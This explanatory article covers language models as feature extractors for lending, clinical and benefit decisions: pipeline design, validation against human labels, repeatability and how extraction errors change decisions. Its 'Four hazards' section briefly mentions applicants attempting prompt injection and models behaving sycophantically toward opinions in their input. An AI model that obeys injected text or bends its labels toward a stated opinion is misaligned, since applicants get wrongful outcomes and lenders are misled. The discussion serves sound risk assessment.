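# Language models as feature extractors in automated high-stakes decisions

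## How a language model feeds an automated decision

Automated decision systems in lending, insurance, medicine and public administration mostly work on tables of data, such as an applicant's income, a patient's heart rate or a count of missed payments. Much of what the organisations using these systems know about a person is in letters, clinical notes and loan officers' reports, which a conventional scoring model cannot use. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions, can serve as an *extractor* that turns each document into one or more *features*, the input variables for a separate *downstream model*. The downstream model, which may be a statistical model or a simple rule, then uses the features to produce a decision about the person.

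### From document to decision

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, 6,000 with stable incomes and 4,000 without. Those without stable incomes default four times as often. The lender cannot observe stability directly, so it asks each applicant for a written statement about work and earnings, and an extractor marks the statement "stable" or "not stable". The lender refuses any loan whose estimated default risk exceeds its *cutoff* of 9%.

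| Applicants | Number | Default rate | Expected defaults | Decision if the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | Approve |
| No stable income | 4,000 | 20% | 800 | Refuse |
| All | 10,000 | 11% | 1,100 | |

The feature is valuable to this lender. Without it, the lender would assign every applicant the average risk of 11%, which is above the cutoff, and would refuse all 10,000.

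Suppose an applicant writes that she has driven for the same delivery firm for four years and that her hours fall every January, and her statement arrives as a scan. Software first converts the scan to plain text. If a file is long, software must also select which parts to give the language model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at two San Diego emergency departments that searches patients' notes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software cuts the notes into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the model only the five pieces most similar to the question, so the model never receives a relevant sentence that the search misses.

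The software then places the text in a prompt, the written instruction to the model. The lender's prompt would define "stable income", list the two permitted answers and specify an output format that other programs can read, commonly JSON. Each prompt in the San Diego hospital system covers one clinical sign and requires a "Yes or No" answer with a short justification. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the system runs each query three times and keeps the majority answer.

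Next, code checks that the model's answer is among the permitted values. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, dropped two of 3,000 scientific abstracts because the model had returned values outside the allowed set. A lender must still answer an applicant whose case fails this check, so it needs a procedure for these cases, such as handing them to a member of staff.

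A valid answer becomes a 1 or a 0 in the applicant's record, ideally alongside the prompt, the model version and the original text. The downstream model uses that digit to estimate the applicant's risk, but not the details in the text, such as the four years of service and the slow Januaries. The system then compares the estimate with the cutoff and approves or refuses the application.

### What an extractor can return

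The lender's label is one of a fixed set of categories. An extractor can also return a fact stated in the document, such as a monthly salary, which anyone with the document can check. Rated judgments are harder to check. Balek and colleagues had Llama 2, a freely downloadable model, grade the methodological rigour of abstracts as low, medium or high, and no single sentence in an abstract is enough to confirm such a grade.

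A summary is still text, so another model must turn it into numbers. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, pasted loan officers' assessments of small Chinese businesses into ChatGPT and asked which factors favoured repayment and which could lead to default. A summary can also add claims. In the paper's example, ChatGPT wrote that a borrower had "a stable social status and some resources", but nothing in the printed extract of the officer's assessment supports this.

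The remaining output is an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the content of a text. Embeddings often predict well, but a reader cannot interpret any single number in the list. This makes an embedding much harder for an applicant to dispute than a label such as "not stable".

### Two ways of connecting the parts

The lender can train its downstream model on the extracted labels. It runs the extractor over the statements of past borrowers, matches the labels to repayment records, and fits a model such as logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of default. The estimate for "stable" is then the default rate among everyone the extractor labelled stable, including those it labelled wrongly. Alternatively, the lender can write a fixed rule that treats the label as true, assigning a 5% probability of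 default to borrowers labelled stable and 20% to the rest. The two methods give the same decisions unless the extractor makes mistakes, in which case their decisions can differ because only training lets the estimates reflect past mistakes.

Training a predictive model requires a record of past outcomes, and a lender observes repayment only for people it accepted. A fixed rule works without that record and is easy to explain, so it is appealing when outcomes are rare or slow to arrive.

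Real systems mix the two. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision making* (2025) sets out a credit system that puts statistical scores beside yes-or-no rules about the applicant's past dealings with the bank. In the San Diego pipeline an older model, COMPOSER, first scores each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert at once. Between 0.5 and 0.75 the extractor searches the notes for some fifty signs and symptoms, and a calculator uses them to rank 19 conditions: severe sepsis and 18 others that resemble it. For a condition *D* and observed signs *S*₁ to *S*ₘ it applies Bayes' rule:

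P(*D* | *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ) = P(*D*) × P(*S*₁ | *D*) × … × P(*S*ₘ | *D*) ÷ P(*S*₁, …, *S*ₘ)

The multiplication is a simplification because it treats the signs as independent once the condition is known. Shashikumar and colleagues tuned the probabilities on past patients, so this stage is trained. The last stage is a fixed rule that fires the alert only if severe sepsis ranks among the top five conditions and the extractor has answered yes to "suspicion of bacterial infection". For a patient in the middle band, one wrong "no" on that feature stops the alert.

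### Why separate reading from deciding

A simpler design is to give the language model the whole file and ask it for the decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tests this on loans, with a prompt that asks for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) compared the two designs in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answer ten yes-or-no questions about each case and trained a logistic regression on the answers. On a balanced test set of home-equity credit reports written out as text, the regression reached 69.0% accuracy. The same language model deciding alone reached 50.7%, about the same as chance, and labelled 81% of the cases "at risk".

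Part of that gap arose because the regression learned from about 400 labelled cases, while the language model alone had seen none. A regression on simple word counts also beat the language model alone, at 62.3%. On news topics, where the category names are self-explanatory, the language model did better alone (89.7%) than with the regression (81.3%). Using a separate regression therefore seems to help when the outcome, such as loan default, depends on patterns that only past cases reveal.

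The sepsis study supports the same conclusion. When the researchers asked their language model directly whether a patient had sepsis, the system caught 34.4% of septic patients, compared with 72.1% when the model only extracted signs. COMPOSER without a language model caught 72.9%, but only 22.6% of its alerts were correct. Adding extraction raised that share to 52.9%. This last figure is probably too high, because the alert fires when severe sepsis is among the top five conditions, but the study counted an alert on a non-septic patient as false only if severe sepsis ranked first.

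Builders also want a model they can inspect. In Butler and colleagues' system, a credit officer can read the ten definitions, the ten answers and the weight of each. The classifier's weights show how much a "yes" added to the estimated risk, but not why the extractor answered "yes". Butler and colleagues warn that the extractor's errors pass straight into the classifier's training data.

Using a short list of readable features can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies with the task. Balek and colleagues compared 62 such features with embeddings of 768 numbers from SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers. In predicting whether a paper would be cited more than the median, accuracy was 59.7% with the readable features and 62.5% with the embeddings. In predicting which of five grades experts had given a paper, it was 35.5% and 40.8%. Balek and colleagues call the performance similar,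 which is fair for the first task but overstates the second result. On other material, with features that a language model had also chosen, accuracy was well below that of word counts in sorting bank customers' queries (59% against 77%) and slightly above it on food recalls (93% against 91%).

In the food result, one of the strongest features was the language model's own guess at the category to be predicted. This lets the model's verdict back into the decision as if it were just another feature, as "appears creditworthy" would in a loan file. A feature's name can also misdescribe what it measures. The "grammar" feature for scientific abstracts correlated only weakly (0.14) with a standard grammar checker, yet it tracked the experts' grades better than the checker did. It was evidently measuring something useful, though perhaps not grammar.

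A more basic reason lenders use text is that small businesses often have no credit history. Wu and colleagues used the AUC to measure how much loan officers' reports improve default prediction. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and 0.5 is guessing. Structured data alone gave 0.616. Adding the officers' own text through an embedding model raised this to 0.667, and using ChatGPT's version of the text instead raised it to 0.710. But the officers' text did better on the area under the precision-recall curve, with 0.203 compared to 0.099 for ChatGPT's version. This measure focuses on how many of the flagged borrowers actually default. Neither ranking is secure, because the data had only 60 defaults among 2,460 loans, with about 18 in the test set. The study also used a release of ChatGPT from February 2023.

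### Inferring what nobody recorded

In some designs, the language model infers facts missing from a person's record as well as reading what is there. *Enhancing Predictive Model Learning via Domain-Knowledge Augmented Latent Feature Mining*, by Li, Shi and Ward, presents one such method, FLAME, which takes structured fields written out as sentences. One trial concerned an Illinois programme that offers people convicted of minor offences rehabilitation instead of jail. Experts wrote 40 chains of reasoning from a client's profile to the support the client would probably need. A language model expanded these into 3,000 synthetic examples, and the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on them. The trained model then assigned each client features such as "substance abuse treatment", which were added to the recorded fields as inputs to an ordinary classifier.

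The other trial used hospital records, and the inferred feature was social support. *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025) gives the example of whether someone is available to look after the patient at home. Li and colleagues report that including social support improved predictions of where patients went after discharge by about 8.64% on average. Their four classifiers gained between 6 and 11 percentage points.

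These gains are large for a feature that contains no new observation of the patient. The language model computes it from fields already in the record and general knowledge that the experts supplied, and the classifiers had apparently not found the same pattern unaided. Li and colleagues judged the inferred features by whether they improved prediction, since the true values were not on file. In one check where the true values were known, they hid the risk level recorded for each client in the rehabilitation programme, and FLAME recovered it 77% of the time, against 58% for the best conventional classifier. This is good evidence that FLAME can infer such features well, but nearly a quarter of the values it inferred were wrong, and a person who loses a place or a loan because of a wrong value has no document to correct.

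### Where such systems run

FLAME and the systems of Balek, Butler and Wu and their colleagues are prototypes tested on past data. The San Diego pipeline also ran on live patients from May 2024, with similar results. It ran in silent mode, meaning staff saw none of its alerts, so the trial could not show any effect on care.

*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a November 2025 transparency record from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes software that the department uses to convert about 25,000 letters a day to text, remove personal data and look for signs that the writer may be in danger or hardship. Flagged letters go on a list for trained staff, and the rest get a subject label such as "change of address". The tool plays no part in decisions on benefit entitlement. It uses BART, a language model far smaller than current ones. DWP tested it before release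 on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters. Staff then reviewed its output daily, but the record gives no figure for the vulnerable people it misses. DWP also considered large language models for *Urgent Journal Messages*, a similar tool that flags pressing messages from benefit claimants, but did not adopt them.

The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 companies in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the reported uses are in internal work, including document analysis, data extraction and decision support. Lenders seem more cautious. In the survey behind McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, 27% of institutions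 were piloting generative AI to synthesise information for credit decisions, and none had fully deployed it.

### Four hazards

An extractor can misread a document, but language models also bring less familiar risks. The model may be sycophantic, meaning that its output drifts toward an opinion expressed in the input. For example, an officer's remark that an applicant "seems unreliable" may shift the label toward "not stable" when the facts in her statement point the other way. A feature may also act as a proxy, carrying information about race, sex or another protected attribute without naming it. Applicants who know that a machine will read their documents can try prompt injection, which is adding text meant to change how the model processes the rest. This risk has been measured best in hiring. If an extractor reports its own confidence, it may also be miscalibrated, so that only 70% of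 the answers it marks as 90% certain are right.

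## Define the feature and check it against human labels

Before the lender can test for any of these hazards, it must decide which answer is right for each document. Underwriters, the people who assess loan applications, might disagree about the delivery driver whose hours fall every January. One might call her income stable because she has worked for four years without a break, while another might call it unstable because her pay varies. If they cannot agree on the label, the lender cannot tell whether the extractor got it right.

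### Write the definition

A written definition should settle such cases in advance. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend behaviourally anchored scales, which tie each permitted value to concrete examples. The lender's might look like this:

| Value | Rule | Anchored example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The statement describes regular pay, a pension or a benefit that has lasted at least 12 months, with no planned end. Seasonal dips are allowed if the work resumes each year. | "Same firm for four years. It's quieter every January." |
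| Not stable | The statement describes income that began less than 12 months ago, has stopped or is due to end. | "My contract finishes in March." |
| Cannot tell | The statement gives too little information to apply either rule. | "I work in construction." |

The lender chose the 12-month limit, and a different limit would define a different feature. Camuffo and colleagues argue that without anchors, a model may fall back on surface qualities such as fluent or promotional language. The lender would then reward applicants for writing well.

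The prompt should contain the whole definition. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026) had models extract patients' smoking, drinking, drug use, living arrangements and employment. In a small test on 30 notes, models found more of these facts when the prompt included the full guidelines for human annotators than when it included a summary written by a language model. The likely reason is that the summary left out details that annotators rely on, such as a separate rule for recording employment status.

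Examples need as much care as rules. Dogan and colleagues put 50 worked examples in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, sometimes copied facts from the examples instead of taking them from the patient's note. One of the published examples labels a patient who "lives alone" as living "with others", apparently by mistake. Even correct examples change the results. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5. Adding one reference answer with the top score to the prompt changed between 35% and 49% of the scores. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed between 20% and 46%. The changed scores may be better, but the lender should settle its examples and their order before it measures anything.

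### Ask for facts and quotations

Whether income is "stable" is still a judgment. The lender can make it easier to check by asking the model when the income began, whether the statement mentions an end date, and whether the work resumes after a break. Ordinary code can then apply the 12-month rule. If the lender refuses the driver because of a wrong start date, she can point to the error.

Each extracted fact should come with a quotation from the document that supports it, so that code can check that the quotation occurs there. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) includes a prompt for hospital discharge summaries that tells the model to find relevant text before assigning a value, and not to infer what the answer "probably" is from a patient's diagnosis or demographics. When a quotation fails the check, the builder needs to know why. *Implicit Framing in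 Obstetric Counseling Notes* (2026) distinguishes invented content from additions such as "incision type not specified", which are consistent with the note but do not appear in it.

A quotation that passes the check proves only that the words appear in the text. "Four years" might refer to how long the applicant has lived at her address, so a person still has to check a sample to confirm that the quotations support the extracted values.

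### Allow "cannot tell", then fix the format and the model

A statement with no start date should produce "cannot tell". The discharge-summary prompt provides the value "not_documented" for this. Dogan and colleagues' system has no such value, and its code deletes any event whose status the model gives as "unknown". A note that mentions alcohol ambiguously then looks the same as one that never mentions it. In a loan file, a similar step could turn missing information into a "no".

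The lender should store "cannot tell" as a separate value and decide what to do when it occurs, such as asking the applicant for payslips. It should also track how often the value occurs, because an extractor can look accurate by returning "cannot tell" for every hard case.

The requested answer format can change a model's answer. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether one business plan was better than another. The model almost always answered "no" when limited to yes or no, but it leaned toward "yes" on a five-point scale and when giving a probability. In another test, asking for ten scores in one prompt instead of in ten separate prompts shifted GPT-4o's scores on one criterion by about 15 points out of 100.

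The lender should keep the wording, the permitted values and the number of questions per prompt constant. It should also pin the model version by requesting a specific dated release instead of whatever the supplier currently offers under the same name. Otherwise, an update by the supplier can change the feature even if the lender's code stays the same.

### Measure repeatability

Repeatability is the easiest property to measure because it can be checked without reference labels. The lender runs the same statements through the extractor many times and counts the answers that change. If identical runs give different answers, an applicant's result depends partly on luck. If rewording the prompt changes the answer, the definition may leave too much open, or the statement may be ambiguous. The lender can also try another supplier's model to see how much the feature depends on the supplier.

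For a single label, Camuffo and colleagues suggest at least three wordings of the prompt and ten runs of each, which comes to 6,000 calls for 200 statements. With more money, they would use up to five wordings, twenty runs and two models.

Gini impurity is one measure of disagreement for a yes-or-no feature. It equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that answer "yes". It is 0 when all runs agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 48 of 64 prompts label a statement "stable", *p* is 0.75 and the impurity is 0.375. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applies this measure to 64 prompts per model to test whether the prompts disagree most on texts that people also find hard to label. The largest increases in impurity were about 0.12. Where prompts do disagree most on the texts that people find hard, the documents with high impurity are good candidates for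 human review.

Repeatability also varies from feature to feature. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models repeatedly labelled psychological themes in songs. Labels for self-esteem were the most stable, and those for seeking recognition were generally less stable. Each model agreed with itself more than with the other models. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels, especially in interpretive tasks. The lender needs a repeatability figure for each feature, because a single figure for the whole extractor would hide the differences between features.

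Camuffo and colleagues trace the variation to five sources:

- an unclear definition of what to measure
- the wording, layout and context of the prompt
- the preferences of the particular model
- the way software reads the label out of the model's output
- the way the system combines repeated answers, along with changes in model version and hardware

In their experiments, such choices moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. These figures need some care because the experiments all used a single pair of business plans. The 85-point shift appeared when the prompt told the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the company's founder, which changes the viewpoint and not just the wording. One of the shifts of about 12 points came from asking which plan was better written instead of which was more likely to succeed, and those questions ought to get different answers. The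 most relevant case for the lender is rewording the same question. This moved results by about 3 to 28 points, and a 28-point shift is still large.

GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first plan also varied across 100 identical calls, from 0.68 to 0.92. All of these values are above one half, so a system that always took the likelier answer would have returned the same label each time. If the system had used the probability itself as a feature, the feature's value would have changed between calls.

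Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language-model labels for high-stakes assessments of individuals, such as hiring, performance evaluation and clinical diagnosis. At most, they would allow the labels as advice to a person, under strict oversight. A loan decision is also a high-stakes assessment of this kind. They argue that such decisions require human accountability, so making the labels more repeatable would not answer their objection. Their experiments are less relevant to this lender, because extracting a stated start date should be far more repeatable than forecasting which business will succeed. A lender that uses the labels anyway should at least limit them to checkable facts and name the person accountable for errors.

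### Test the effect of irrelevant content

An extractor that gives the same answer on every run can still respond to the wrong things, such as a statement's length or spelling. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested for this in a system built much like the lender's. In that system, language models extract features from students' written answers about workplace and study dilemmas, and a regression turns the features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers and scored them again.

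| Change to the answers | Average score (3.11 before) |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence restating the scenario | 3.12 |
| Paste in a second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Corrupt 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Corrupt 40% of characters | 2.24 |
| Pair the answer with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The system was largely robust to padding and to any plausible amount of bad spelling. Simplifying the vocabulary and sentences also had little effect. But this was one low-stakes test, and both researchers work for the company that runs it. Individual scores can also change without changing the average, as would happen if half the students gained half a point and the other half lost half a point.

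Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked a broader question and got less reassuring results. They had four models score the overall hospitalisation risk of 50 synthetic psychiatric patients, each described by 15 relevant details. They then added up to 50 details they considered clinically insignificant, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, and measured how far each patient's score moved in either direction.

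Instability grew with the number of added details in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the usual 5% significance level, and in 8 at the stricter threshold the researchers had set. It grew under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, but under only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results are more mixed than the abstract suggests, which says that instability rose across all models and prompts.

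Some movement would have occurred anyway, since each score was an average of five runs and two such averages rarely match exactly. A few of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, may also bear on psychiatric risk. Still, some of the reasons that the models gave are hard to defend. One response added 0.5 to the risk score for having a driving licence, and another subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual. (A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score.)

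The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results, but the results are consistent with the advice to extract narrow facts. Eye colour has no obvious bearing on when a job began, but a model asked about overall risk can use anything in the file, including eye colour.

The lender can check its own extractor with a paired test, which compares the extractor's labels for two versions of a document that differ in only one respect. The lender might add a paragraph about a hobby, introduce typing errors or rewrite the statement in simpler English. It should then count how many labels change in each direction, because each change could alter a decision about a person.

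### Compare the extractor with reference labels

An extractor can pass all these checks and still be wrong. To measure accuracy, the lender needs *reference labels*, the values that qualified people assign to the same documents. It should draw the documents at random from those the system will receive, including bad scans and one-line statements. The underwriters should label them without seeing the extractor's answers. The lender should exclude any documents it used to write the prompt, because it has already adjusted the prompt to suit them.

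A reference label records what the document supports, which may not be the truth. If an applicant lies convincingly about her job, even a perfect extractor will return "stable". Detecting the lie requires outside evidence, such as bank records.

Suppose the underwriters label 1,000 statements and, to keep the arithmetic simple, neither they nor the extractor answer "cannot tell".

| Reference label | Extractor: stable | Extractor: not stable | Total |
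|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Not stable | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the extractor marks as true, here 540 of 600, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of false cases that it marks as false, here 340 of 400, or 85%. The lender needs both figures because the 60 applicants whose stable incomes were missed may be refused a loan, while the 60 wrongly marked as stable may get a loan they cannot repay. If the extractor can answer "cannot tell", the lender should also report how often it does so for truly stable statements, because excluding those cases would overstate sensitivity.

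The extractor and the underwriters agree on 88% of statements, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Both call 60% of statements stable, so if they assigned their labels at random they would still agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.75

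A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Camuffo and colleagues' experiments, two Gemini models agreed on 75% of their choices but had a kappa of 0, because one of them picked the same business plan every time. The 75% was just how often the other model picked that plan. Kappa is useful for judging how well people agree with each other, but it does not separate false positives from false negatives, so it cannot replace sensitivity and specificity.

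The same extractor can do well on one feature and worse on another. The best model in Dogan and colleagues' study found 89% of the annotated details about alcohol but only 74% of those about drugs. An overall figure of 83% would overstate how well it finds details about drug use.

Reading the errors is as useful as counting them. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked test scores that a model had extracted from 200 random notes, and the researchers later extended the check to 600. They sorted 11 errors by cause. In four, the model missed a value that lay outside the text being searched. A builder can fix this kind of error without changing the model. The researchers concluded that the errors were random rather than systematic, but 11 errors are too few to establish this.

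### When the experts disagree

At least two underwriters, and preferably three, should label each statement independently, and the lender should calculate their agreement before they discuss any case. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists several causes of disagreement, including untrained annotators, unclear guidelines and a subjective task. If the definition is unclear, the lender should rewrite it and have the underwriters label a fresh sample. If a statement lacks the necessary information, the underwriters should label it "cannot tell".

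Trained people sometimes disagree even when the definition is clear and they have enough information. A majority vote would then make the reference label look more certain than it is. The lender could record the split and send similar cases to staff, or replace the feature with a narrower fact that people do agree on. Asking several language models to settle the disagreement is a poor alternative. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree more than human annotators do on contested subjects, so their consensus can hide a real dispute. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language-model labels altogether where disagreement among experts reflects genuine uncertainty.

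### The alternative annotator test

When experts disagree somewhat, even a good human annotator will not match the majority every time, so it is hard to know what score the extractor should reach. Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test, which compares the extractor with each expert in turn. It needs at least three people, who usually label 50 to 100 documents.

Suppose three underwriters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, label 100 statements. The lender first compares the extractor with Ana. For each statement, it calculates what share of Ben's and Chloe's labels match the extractor's and what share match Ana's. Whichever has the higher share does better on that statement. Say the extractor does better on 6 statements, Ana does better on 8, and they tie on 86. Ties count for both, so the extractor does at least as well as Ana on 92% of statements (ρ_f = 0.92), and Ana does at least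 as well as the extractor on 94% (ρ_h = 0.94).

The null hypothesis, which the extractor must overturn, is

ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the extractor has to be significantly above 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74. A paired *t*-test on these figures gives *t* = −4.8, which easily rejects the null hypothesis, and the extractor "wins" against Ana. With no allowance it would not win, as it did slightly worse than she did.

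The lender repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe, correcting for multiple tests. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators the extractor beats, and the extractor passes if this rate is at least 0.5. With three underwriters, it must beat at least two.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also differed between features within the same task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

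Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance. In a comparison of four models, nearly all passed on every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, yet documents that need an expert are often the ones where a mistake does the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes can justify a different allowance, and they suggest stricter winning rates for high-stakes uses. For loans, a small allowance makes more sense, and the lender should choose it before seeing any results.

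### Testing without a fixed panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every document, which is awkward for a lender whose underwriters work in shifts. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs at least three human labels per document, which can come from anyone qualified.

The AltRA-Test draws three human labels for each document, then makes a second set in which the extractor's label replaces one of the three. It calculates the agreement in each set with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two annotators. It repeats this hundreds of times on random resamples of the documents. The extractor passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, agreement in the mixed set stays above human agreement minus a margin. For sets of three labels, the default margin is

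0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement in the mixed set must stay above 0.56. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. The test is therefore stricter when people agree more closely, as underwriters should on a start date. Random labels can pass once human agreement falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

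The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). The figure rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt, though trying several prompts on the same documents gives a model extra chances to pass. Results varied widely by task. Every model passed on opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90.

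There is some evidence that passing the test reflects real accuracy. On one image dataset with known answers, human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, 88% of the models that were better than the human annotators passed with 100 documents, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse models passed.

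### Why matching an average annotator is not enough

Both tests help decide whether a language model can replace one more human annotator, but a lender has to decide whether the label is good enough to justify refusing someone a loan. Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. If underwriters routinely mistake seasonal work for unstable work, an extractor that makes the same mistake will pass the test.

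An agreement score is also a poor guide to who bears the errors. Two extractors could each make 100 mistakes on the 1,000 statements, with a strict one marking 100 applicants with stable incomes "not stable" and a lenient one marking 100 applicants without stable incomes "stable". Both would agree with the reference labels 90% of the time, and their kappas would be almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). If the lender applies its fixed rule, the strict extractor causes 100 wrongful refusals, while the lenient one causes 100 loans at a 20% risk of default, or about 20 expected defaults.

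Agreement with human annotators can be especially misleading when a feature is rare. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts gave summaries the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed the test on consistency while the other models failed, apparently because it also gave most summaries the top mark. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. An extractor that never reported a rare warning sign could pass in much the same way, even though its sensitivity would be zero. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for such cases, but measuring sensitivity directly is simpler.

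A good average can also hide poor results for one group. Four models passed the AltRA-Test on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups of annotators, three of the four failed for Latinx annotators. These failures show a mismatch with one group's judgments. Error rates among different groups of applicants need a separate test.

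An extractor can also repeat the same mistake across many applicants. If it misreads the phrase "zero-hours contract", it may do so for every applicant who uses it. Different underwriters tend to make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them misjudges might do better with another.

### How many documents to label

Labelling 100 statements may be enough for an annotator test, but it gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. About 60 of the 100 would be truly stable. If the extractor found 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 82% to 98%, so the extractor could be missing anywhere from about 2% to 18% of stable earners.

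To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the usual formula for the number of cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 3 points, this gives 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03², or about 384 documents. These must all be truly positive, because negative documents don't affect sensitivity. The lender needs a random sample of about 640 statements to get that many, since 60% of its applicants have stable incomes. A specificity of 0.85 with the same margin requires about 544 statements from people without stable incomes, and so a larger random sample of about 1,360.

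For a sign that appears in only 2% of documents, a random sample would need about 19,200 documents to include 384 positive ones. The builder can reduce this number by labelling more of the documents that the extractor or a keyword search flags, along with a random sample of the rest, and then weighting each result to correct for the uneven selection. The random sample is essential because the cases the extractor missed are among the documents it did not flag. The extractor's confidence scores cannot replace that sample until someone has checked them against reference labels too. The lender can also use the labels to correct the downstream model's estimates for extraction errors.

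Each group that the lender reports separately needs its own 384 truly positive documents, so four age bands would need 1,536. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and has the usual share of stable incomes, a random sample would need 12,800 documents to include 384 positives from that group, but the lender has only 10,000 applicants. The lender would have to sample from that group directly and may need to collect statements over several years. Even with 384 positives in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between their sensitivities is about 4 points.

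## How extraction errors change decisions

Once the lender knows the extractor's sensitivity and specificity, it can calculate how the extractor's mistakes affect its loans. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.80. Of the 6,000 applicants with stable incomes, the extractor labels 5,400 correctly and misses 600. Of the 4,000 applicants without stable incomes, it labels 3,200 correctly and mislabels 800 as stable.

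| Extractor's label | Truly stable | Truly not stable | Total | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5,400 | 800 | 6,200 | 270 + 160 = 430 | 6.9% |
| Not stable | 600 | 3,200 | 3,800 | 30 + 640 = 670 | 17.6% |

The label still separates safer borrowers from riskier ones, but less sharply than the truth does. The true gap in default rates is 15 percentage points. The gap between the labels is 10.7 points, because each labelled group contains people who belong in the other:

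gap between labels = true gap × (*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of people with stable income among those labelled "stable" (5,400 ÷ 6,200 = 0.871), and *b* is the share among those labelled "not stable" (600 ÷ 3,800 = 0.158). The gap is 15 × (0.871 − 0.158) = 10.7. Statisticians call this shrinkage from 15 to 10.7 attenuation.

The calculation assumes *random error*, meaning that among applicants with the same true income status, the extractor is as likely to mislabel those who will repay as those who will default.

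### Trained models and fixed rules

A downstream model trained on the extractor's past labels learns default rates of 6.9% for applicants labelled "stable" and 17.6% for the others. For 10,000 similar new applicants, it predicts 430 defaults in the first group and 670 in the second, and both predictions are right on average. The fixed rule assigns 5% to everyone labelled "stable", so it predicts 310 defaults where about 430 will occur. A lender that uses the fixed rule to set interest rates or reserves will set them too low to cover those defaults.

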